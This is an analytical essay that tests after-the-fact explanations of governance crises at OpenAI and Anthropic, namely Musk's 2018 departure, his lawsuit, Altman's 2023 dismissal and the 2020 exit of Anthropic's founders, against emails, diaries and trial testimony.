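# How Governance Crises at AI Organizations Are Explained Afterwards, and Which Explanations the Evidence Supported

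## Mission-based control, and how a later explanation can be tested

Mission-driven governance is a set of legal and organizational arrangements meant to put a stated public purpose ahead of investors' returns. Several developers of advanced AI have adopted some version of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a business under the charity's control. Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, lets trustees with no financial stake in the company elect part of its board.

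Since 2018 AI organizations have had a series of public crises. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and the future founders of Anthropic began leaving in 2020. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a source of money for AI safety research, collapsed in 2022. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Participants and journalists usually explained such events within hours or days, but the emails, memos and sworn testimony needed to test their explanations often took years to come out. Many surfaced only in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

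### Why put a charity above investors

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how investors usually gain influence over a startup. Venture capital firms buy preferred shares and take seats on the board, through which they influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. OpenAI's founders did not want this arrangement. "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders," Altman told an interviewer in 2015.

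Their reason was the technology they hoped to build. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI (2019) announced its new corporate form, it listed three dangers: machines pursuing badly specified goals, malicious people subverting the systems, and an economy growing out of control without improving human lives. An investor gains from speed and bears only a small part of such harms. OpenAI therefore promised to merge with a like-minded organization if necessary to avoid a competitive race, even if its investors then received nothing.

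A public benefit corporation is a milder form of mission-based control. It is a for-profit company whose directors, under Delaware law, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Fan and Nguyen point out that the statute gives the benefit no particular weight and leaves the balancing to the directors. A charity's directors have no shareholders' interests to consider. OpenAI has combined the two structures since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its business is now a public benefit corporation that the charity still controls.

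Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, also recurs in these disputes. It has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Fan and Nguyen describe three people who served on OpenAI's board (Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) as adherents and suggest that ideology may have influenced the board's decisions. Their evidence is mostly affiliation, such as advisory posts and links to a funder, which makes a motive possible but does not show that anyone acted on it.

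### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI, Inc. incorporated in Delaware on December 8, 2015, as a nonprofit without stock. Its founding certificate, filed with California in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), commits it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. The certificate irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to that purpose and bars any private person from benefiting from its income or assets.

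The corporation had no shareholders to elect its directors. Under the bylaws of January 2016, the members elected the board, and the directors were the only members, so the board chose its own successors.

Under the same bylaws, a majority of the members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The board could remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause, subject to any employment contract, but it needed either a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or the written consent of every director. Together, these rules let a majority act without warning. It could first remove the directors who would object, and the remaining directors could then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

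The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended the text by then. The 2016 version is therefore a good guide to the rules of 2023, but it does not prove what they were.

In 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and announced what it called a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could hold stakes in this partnership, but their returns were capped. For the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so a backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes a press comment that a cap so high "might as well not exist".

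The provisions around the cap mattered more for control than the cap itself. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes at once, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

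By 2023 there were four layers, which Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, trace through tax filings and OpenAI's own descriptions:

1. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., with its board of directors.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, a company that the charity wholly owned and that held the right to manage the two entities below it.
3. OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their capped stakes.
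4. OpenAI LLC, a further company in which the partnership had the majority and Microsoft a minority.

The charity controlled this chain through management rights and did not need to own most of the business. Aprill and colleagues infer from the tax filings that the charity's share of the partnership was 50 percent or less. The lowest company's operating agreement included a warning to investors that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

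Microsoft accepted these terms. Fan and Nguyen put its total investment at $13.75 billion, starting with $1 billion in 2019, much of it as cloud computing. Accounts of what it got in return differ. Aprill and colleagues say it received 49 percent of the lowest company, whereas Fan and Nguyen say that instead of ordinary equity it received a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a certain portion of its money. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and gained a non-voting observer only after the 2023 crisis. The charity's board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover that technology.

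The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that the board holding this authority had shrunk to six people by November 2023, for a company with a reported value of $80 billion. Three were executives: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, McCauley and the technology entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI had described its board as majority independent, but outsiders now made up only half of it. Four votes were enough to remove anyone.

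OpenAI's directors owed a duty to the charitable purpose, and state attorneys general could enforce it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, lists this enforcement among the most important safeguards in the old arrangement. But nothing in the documents gave the board control over Microsoft's money and computing power or the staff's willingness to stay, all of which the business depended on. Three days after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) suggested that OpenAI's success, and the billions it had attracted, might cause the structure to fail.

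### Three questions that get merged

A crisis of this kind raises three separate questions: why the people in charge made the decision, why they made it when they did, and why it succeeded or failed. The reasons for a dismissal lie in what the directors believed. Its timing may depend on something different, such as a director's resignation that changed the count of votes, or a document that someone handed over that week. Whether it lasts depends largely on people outside the board, including employees, investors and possible successors.

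Accounts written afterwards tend to give one answer to all three questions. Feldman and colleagues treat Altman's dismissal and return as a single episode in a struggle between profit and public benefit. They cite reports that directors worried about rapid commercialization, and say that 91 percent of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. The threat is good evidence about why the board lost but hardly any evidence about why it acted, because commercial pressure could have reversed a dismissal that had little to do with commerce. The employees' motives are also unclear, since many of them stood to cash in on a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion, as Aprill and colleagues observe.

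### What counts as evidence, and how it misleads

The documents that deserve the most trust are emails, messages, memos and diary entries that people wrote at the time, without knowing how things would turn out and not for later publication. But people write memos to persuade a particular reader, and the documents that emerge from a lawsuit are largely the ones that one side or the other wanted a jury to see. Bylaws and certificates are reliable evidence of what a board could do, but they don't explain why it acted.

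Sworn testimony ranks next. It includes depositions, in which lawyers question a witness before trial and record the answers for use in court. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can test each answer against the documents. But witnesses often speak years after the events and may have much to gain or lose from the outcome. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk owned a competing AI company and Altman's job was at stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the organization and profit from it. Readers of press reports on a trial can also easily mistake a lawyer's accusation for a witness's answer. According to the Daily Journal, the judge had to remind the jury during Altman's cross-examination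 that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". The trial ended without a finding on who had told the truth about 2023, because the jury decided that Musk had sued too late.

A commissioned review is an inquiry that the organization under examination orders and pays for. The investigators may see files and interview people that outsiders cannot reach, but the organization sets the question and decides how much to publish. A review can also establish whether an executive's conduct required dismissal without establishing why the directors dismissed him, or the reverse.

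Memoirs and interviews can be rich in detail, but they rank lower because the speaker faces no penalty for error, knows the outcome and has a reputation to protect. They may also underrepresent critics, since some departing employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticize the employer.

Anonymous reports rank last as evidence, although they are usually published first and are sometimes right. Readers cannot tell what the source had to gain or whether the source was present. Repetition then makes the reports seem better supported than they are. Fan and Nguyen, for example, repeat in a law journal the claim that OpenAI's board struggles came to a head over commercialization, with Altman and Brockman on one side and Sutskever and his allies on the other. They attribute it to "one source" and cite a newspaper story from the week of the crisis.

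The ranking is a starting point, and particular facts can change it. For example, an admission that damages the speaker is stronger evidence than a self-serving email, and two newspapers quoting the same unnamed person count as one source.

An explanation tested against such evidence receives one of four verdicts. *Supported* means that documents from the time, or sworn testimony from people with different stakes, confirm the explanation, and that no evidence of similar weight contradicts it. *Partly supported* means that the evidence confirms only part of the explanation, for example that a factor was present but not that it was decisive. *Contradicted* means that stronger evidence conflicts with something that must be true for the explanation to hold. *Unresolved* means that the evidence is missing, or that sources of about equal weight disagree. Each verdict applies to an explanation as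 an answer to one of the three questions, so the same explanation can receive different verdicts for different questions. The verdicts are not judgments about whether anyone lied or whether the decision was a good one.

### "Not consistently candid"

The best-known official explanation in the field shows why the questions need separating. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process," that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors, and that this had made their job harder. The board gave no example, did not say what he had been less than candid about, and did not explain why it was acting that day.

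Sworn testimony later gave the phrase considerable support. When a lawyer asked Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, whether Altman had been candid with her, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a journalist's post reproduced in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Murati was not a director, so her testimony is only indirect evidence for the board's claim. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were directors, and The Mendocino Voice counts them and Murati as four witnesses who testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman told the court that he disagreed with their assessments.

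If the board's phrase was accurate, the board had a reason for concern about the mission that many readers missed at the time. OpenAI's bylaws allowed directors to rely in good faith on what the company's officers told them, and part-time directors of a charity have few other ways to learn what its business is doing. If the chief executive's reports are unreliable, the board cannot tell whether the business is serving the mission.

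Even so, the phrase explains little, because it fits nearly every rival account of the dismissal. The directors could have complained of a lack of candour whether the quarrel was about safety, Altman's outside business interests or his treatment of colleagues. A statement that is about equally likely under each account gives no reason to prefer one of them. Altman, who had an obvious interest in the matter, testified that he had "doubts that was the full reason".

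It explains the timing even less well. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Concerns that old may well be the reason for the decision, but something else must explain why four directors acted on them that week. The board's statement also can't explain why the dismissal failed, because the board wrote it before anyone outside had reacted.

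## Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018

OpenAI explained Musk's departure in two sentences of a February 2018 post about new donors, nearly six years before its board dismissed Altman. It announced that Musk would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". It said that Tesla, his car company, was becoming more focused on AI, and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported the news in the same terms that week.

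Musk and OpenAI gave very different accounts once they had become opponents. Musk founded a competing company, xAI, in March 2023 and first sued OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI (2024) then wrote that Musk had demanded majority equity and full control, and that when he did not get them "he walked away and told us we would fail". Musk accuses his co-founders Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a nonprofit and then turning it into a business. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) quotes the accusation that they "stole a charity".

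Musk could have left OpenAI's board because of a conflict of interest or because he failed to gain control. The accusation that a charity was stolen mostly concerns later events, since OpenAI did not announce its capped-profit company until March 2019. It could explain his departure only if he already believed in early 2018 that his co-founders were giving up on the nonprofit. It therefore matters who wanted a for-profit company in 2017, and on what terms.

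### The 2017 negotiations

Most of the published documents come from two posts that OpenAI wrote while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose the extracts and cut some of them. But the collection is more useful than its origin suggests, because Musk wrote many of the emails and several passages embarrass OpenAI.

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure from the beginning. When Altman outlined a Delaware nonprofit in November 2015, Musk replied that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

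The question of whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit came up again in the summer of 2017 because of the cost of computing. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota and needed far more computing power than it had expected. On July 12 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, although he thought less than $10 billion would be enough to build AGI. The next day Brockman described a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI. Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On July 21 Brockman proposed to Musk that the nonprofit do the research until the end of 2017 and a for-profit company take over in 2018. Musk answered that he had "a tentative game plan". After OpenAI's program beat top Dota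 players in one-on-one matches on August 11, Musk wrote that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI".

Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all favoured some kind of for-profit company by August. They then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would own and run it.

Zilis told Brockman on September 4 that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. According to OpenAI, Musk also said on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, but the company has published no record of that call.

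In an email of September 13, Musk proposed that his investment would give him the right to appoint four directors, while the common shareholders would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's summary of the email leaves out the second half of that sentence. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 he would have had a quarter of the votes.

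The omission makes Musk's proposal look more extreme than it was, but another rule in the same email weakens his reassurance. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked any new director, so with all four in place he could have kept his four-to-three majority indefinitely.

On September 15 Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk had discussed the plan shortly before on a call with Brockman and Sutskever. According to notes of the call in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (the founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation). He added that the nonprofit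 "should still exist in some form". Musk's lawyers later quoted the words about philanthropy in a court filing but left out those about a corporation.

The talks ended on September 20. In an email headed "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while admitting that he hated the job. They did not want to create a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

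Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman in the email. They wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. OpenAI's later account, in which a single founder wanted too much power, leaves most of this out. The Associated Press article *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, carried by ABC News, describes a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive, a post Musk had also wanted.

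Musk replied the same day, "Discussions are over." He told the others they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure".

This exchange is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that the talks failed over control. Brockman gave a similar account under oath, testifying that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). But the emails also help Musk's case. By September 20 he had asked for a commitment in return for his money and named the danger he later sued over, and Altman had replied warmly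 about the nonprofit.

### The Tesla proposal and Brockman's diary

Parts of OpenAI's account of the next few weeks are supported only by its own statements. It says that in early October Zilis passed on new terms from Musk, who wanted two more board seats and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a period and not to recruit OpenAI's staff. They never agreed. Musk then argued for moving OpenAI into Tesla, where it would have immediately had a billion-dollar budget. Neither of OpenAI's posts reproduces that offer, but Brockman's notes from the time confirm that the founders were discussing it. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be their only strategy, and Brockman wrote that they would have liked the B-corp best but "prefer the non-profit to tesla".

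Brockman's notes come from a private journal that Musk's lawyers obtained through pretrial discovery. Because he was writing for himself, the journal is more trustworthy than almost any other evidence in the case. Both sides have quoted it selectively, and the entry they dispute most is dated November 6, 2017.

Musk's filing quoted Brockman's conclusion, after a breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp". In the longer extract, Brockman adds that it was "not super clear how we get there". He ranks a B-corp with an appropriate control structure first, a nonprofit with a lot of funding second, and quitting to start something new third. The entry shows a clear preference for a for-profit company, but not a settled plan to create one behind Musk's back.

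The filing also quoted Brockman's remark that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI interprets the remark as a reason for refusing the commitment Musk had demanded. That reading fits the words better than Musk's, since Brockman was warning himself against making a false promise.

OpenAI has a harder time explaining another line, in which Brockman wrote that he could not see them creating a for-profit company without a nasty fight, and that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". This was only a prediction, but Brockman thought the accusation would be true. OpenAI replies that the founders' preference was no secret and that they had shared it with Musk and his staff. The July messages show this for the period before the talks collapsed, but they can't show what Musk knew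 in November, after Altman had expressed enthusiasm to him for the nonprofit.

Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He was arguing in November 2017 against a step that nobody had taken, though Musk treats the entry as a confession. Musk had resigned by the time OpenAI created its capped-profit company. OpenAI sent him the announcement in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI has also published a 2022 message in which Altman recalls offering him equity when the company was set up. The entry does establish that one of the founders saw a moral problem in building the business without Musk, who had paid for much of the non-profit. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide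 70 percent of the cash.

Brockman's diary also weakens OpenAI's claim that Musk "walked away." In the same entry, Brockman wrote, "The true answer is that we want him out." OpenAI now acknowledges that in early November the founders considered removing Musk from the board. They did not remove him, and Brockman recorded Sutskever's view that doing so would be morally wrong.

A 2017 journal entry and the admission in the September email show that Brockman also considered his personal wealth, though they can't show how much it mattered to him compared with the need to pay for computing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes the entry, in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury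 he feared Elon Musk*, Musk's side used the diary to portray Brockman as an opportunist, and he then tried to put it in a better light when OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him.

### From the January email to the resignation

Over the winter the founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, to raise $10 billion. OpenAI writes that Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018. On January 31 he rejected it by email, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

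The same email comes closest to giving Musk's own reasons for leaving. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. He thought expanding OpenAI would require far more donated money and a stronger board. If things did not improve, he would reduce his involvement to "near zero" and "publicly reduce my association", because he did not want people to overestimate his influence there. In its heading for the email, OpenAI says Musk predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but the email does not propose a merger.

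In his answer that night, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" and that its duty should be to humanity. He also reported that some people wanted to donate but that there was a "very large appetite for investments", and that Altman was working on a new way of raising funds. A reader could take this as either reassurance about the nonprofit or notice that it would probably change.

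Musk said goodbye to the staff on February 20. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to pursue their own way of raising billions of dollars a year and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only company that could obtain that much money. In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically.

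The public announcement was therefore accurate about Tesla but left out almost everything else. Its statement that Musk would continue to donate also looks doubtful in hindsight. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI, and according to the Daily Journal, OpenAI later argued in court that his direct donations had ended that year.

### The lawsuit of 2024 to 2026

Musk dropped his first suit, which was in California state court, and filed a broader one in federal court on August 5, 2024. Local News Matters reported that the new suit added claims under antitrust, securities and racketeering law. Musk amended the complaint on November 14 to add Microsoft and others as defendants, and the amended version contained 26 claims, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

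Musk's central claim was breach of a charitable trust. A person who gives money for a particular charitable purpose can bind the recipient to use it for that purpose, and Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and its technology would be open source. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment, meaning the defendants had kept a benefit they had no right to. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that no such trust existed, that nobody had made Musk a false promise, and that he had no right to sue over cash he had not given directly. It also argued that he had brought the fraud and unjust enrichment claims too late.

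Sources differ on how much Musk donated. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million, the most common figure in reports of the trial, while Fortune (2025) puts the total at about $45 million. Non-cash contributions, which OpenAI's motion treats separately, may explain some of the difference.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was pending. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed and pointed to evidence that Musk himself had contemplated a for-profit company. In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) notes that she let Musk sue even though he had made his gifts through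 an intermediary.

Jury selection began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and Musk took the stand the next day, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported. He sought Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, an end to the for-profit structure, and damages that The Decoder (2026) puts at $134 billion. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. That reduced his direct financial interest in winning, but xAI still stood to gain from a weakened competitor.

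On May 18, after a three-week trial, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The American Bazaar quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

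Under the statute of limitations, Musk's claims were too late if he knew or should have known of the harm before August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022, or November 14, 2021, depending on the count. The August dates fall three and two years before he filed his federal complaint, and the November date falls three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI said he had known of its plans for years. Al Jazeera's *Musk vs Altman* reports testimony that Altman sent Musk documents in 2018 about raising billions of dollars through a for-profit structure.

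The Decoder reports from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on the allegations. A jury could find that Musk sued too late whether it thought that Altman and Brockman had wronged him in 2019 or had never wronged him. Musk wrote afterwards, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, that the only open question was "WHEN they did it", but the jury had not found that they did it.

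The evidence about timing still bears on the older dispute. The more Musk knew about the for-profit plans in 2017 and 2018, the harder it is to believe that his co-founders hid them from him, although he could have known about the plans without consenting to them. The trial's outcome does not change the value of the emails and the diary as evidence, and the trial added sworn testimony about them from people who had been present at the time.

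Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether the appeal has gone forward. Reversing the ruling on the deadline could reopen the question of a charitable trust, while upholding it would leave that question unanswered.

### Verdicts on the three accounts

The conflict with Tesla is *partly supported* as the reason for Musk's departure. He intended to build advanced AI there, and Tesla had already recruited the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI. But the announcement called the conflict a "potential future" one, although it was well under way by February 2018, and did not mention the quarrel that had led to it.

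OpenAI's later claim that the 2017 talks collapsed because the others refused to give Musk control is *supported*, mainly by his own emails and by what Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him at the time. Its claim that he left because his bid for control failed is only *partly supported*. Five months passed between the two events, the other founders had privately wanted him out, and his January email complained mostly about money, Google and a weak board. Musk threatened on January 31 to withdraw unless OpenAI changed course, and he left three weeks later. The best explanation for the timing is therefore that he lost confidence in OpenAI's funding, and this is *supported*.

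Musk's account is *contradicted* as an explanation for his departure. He had proposed a for-profit company himself, and he told the court that he did not know of a completed breach until 2023, so a breach can hardly have been why he left the board in 2018. His complaint that the founders were not fully open with him in late 2017 is *partly supported* by Brockman's diary. Whether they later broke a binding promise about his donations is *unresolved* because the jury did not decide that question.

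## The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI was as polite about its next major departure as it had been about Musk's. On December 29, 2020, it announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving (OpenAI, 2020). He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years to come, and OpenAI quoted Amodei thanking him. The project was Anthropic, which Amodei, his sister Daniela and the others made public in May 2021.

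The parting was much less friendly than the announcement suggested. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, described it in The Atlantic in September 2026, and two Chinese articles summarize his account in detail. QbitAI (量子位) recounts in *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) that seven people announced their resignations at an all-staff video meeting, and that OpenAI removed them from the call, cut off their email and locked their laptops remotely. The seven had already been discussing in a private group chat which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

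The exit negotiations became known as "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees Amodei could take, how long each would refrain from recruiting the other's staff, and whether they could criticize each other in public. Because they were bargaining over public criticism, both sides had a good reason to write a warm announcement.

OpenAI's announced explanation, that the group wanted more research and less product work, is *partly supported*. It matches a long memo Amodei wrote during his final weeks there, but it leaves out the group's distrust of the people they were leaving. In the memo, he contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address AI's dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe the memo in a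 Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

Most of the evidence about that distrust comes from participants who are now competitors. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so it also benefits commercially from one version of the story. The journalists probably interviewed many of the same people, so their accounts are not fully independent.

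### The Microsoft deal

The most common explanation is that Amodei's group objected to OpenAI's commercialization, especially the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in July 2019. OpenAI seemed wary of commerce at the time. It wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to "build a product, but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Eleven months later, it launched a commercial product based on GPT-3.

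Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with about 260 people, gives the most detailed account of how Altman described the Microsoft deal to staff. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (China Entrepreneur, 中国企业家杂志, 2026) retells this part of the book. Altman told an all-staff meeting that Microsoft's values fitted OpenAI's mission, that OpenAI had made almost no compromises and that its commercial obligations were fairly loose. After the deal was done, some members of Amodei's team concluded that Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. They worried that OpenAI would find it hard to stop Microsoft from using a model that proved unsafe.

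One member of the team told Hao that OpenAI obviously needed to raise money and would do commercial things, but was troubled that it was trading away something it did not yet fully understand. The objection was to the terms of the deal, not to doing business. Hao's account is good evidence of what the team believed, but showing that Altman misdescribed the deal would require comparing his words with the contract.

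A second dispute concerned the "merge and assist" clause of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which committed OpenAI to join forces with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI instead of racing it. According to Tech Brew's summary of Amodei's private notes, protecting this clause was his top safety demand in the Microsoft negotiations, and he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

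Roose gives a different version, in which Amodei wanted to deny Microsoft a veto over any future acquisition of OpenAI and Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Altman may have hidden the veto if Amodei discovered it for himself, but if Altman told him about Microsoft's refusal, they openly disagreed about what OpenAI should concede. Altman has said that he does not remember Amodei confronting him about the provision.

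Several facts count against the Microsoft deal as the main cause. Amodei has rejected that explanation, and his conduct at the time is consistent with his denial. He stayed for 17 months after the investment and accepted a promotion during that time. Microsoft was to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 specialized chips as part of the deal, and in Hao's account Amodei proposed using all of them to train GPT-3. Some researchers thought this was reckless and wanted to scale up gradually.

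The dispute over products grew in 2020. Amodei wanted OpenAI to gain a technical lead and use the extra time for safety research before releasing anything. Early that year Altman and Brockman pushed ahead with plans to sell access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets customers' software use a model without having a copy of it. Amodei's team feared that an early release would take time away from safety work. The safety staff gave way after hearing a rumour that Google was about to release a model of similar size, though Google did not release one at that time. OpenAI opened the service in June without a filter for harmful content.

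On September 22 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Hao writes that Microsoft also gained access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Several people, including Amodei, then complained separately to the board about Altman. They felt he was making major decisions before they had properly discussed them. Amodei began asking close colleagues whether they should start a company.

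This sequence makes the licence more likely than the original investment to explain why the group left when it did. But the group also had a practical reason to hurry. According to China Entrepreneur, they expected the cost of training models to keep rising and thought the chance to start an independent company would not last. It is unclear whether the licence or this calculation mattered more.

The Microsoft deal is *partly supported* as a reason for leaving. Its terms, and the way staff learned about them, added to the group's distrust. The broader claim about commercialization is also *partly supported*. Long, citing Roose's article, reports that Amodei disliked the decision to commercialize OpenAI and thought it betrayed the founders' promise to work free of any need for financial returns. But Amodei reserved a quarter of the ideal company for the market in a memo he wrote as he left.

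### Distrust of OpenAI's leaders

Amodei's account has been fairly consistent. In a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said his group had realized around 2019 that AI systems would keep improving as developers used more computing power and data. He said OpenAI's leaders accepted this, but for reasons he declined to go into, he and his colleagues "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously" when it came to making the systems safe.

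He has been more direct about trust. According to The Decoder, he said he left because he had lost faith in the leaders' sincerity, not over technical disagreements. In June 2026 he asked a Bloomberg interviewer why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). His sister, Daniela Amodei, emphasizes the attraction of the new company. "We were running towards something versus running away from something," she said in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

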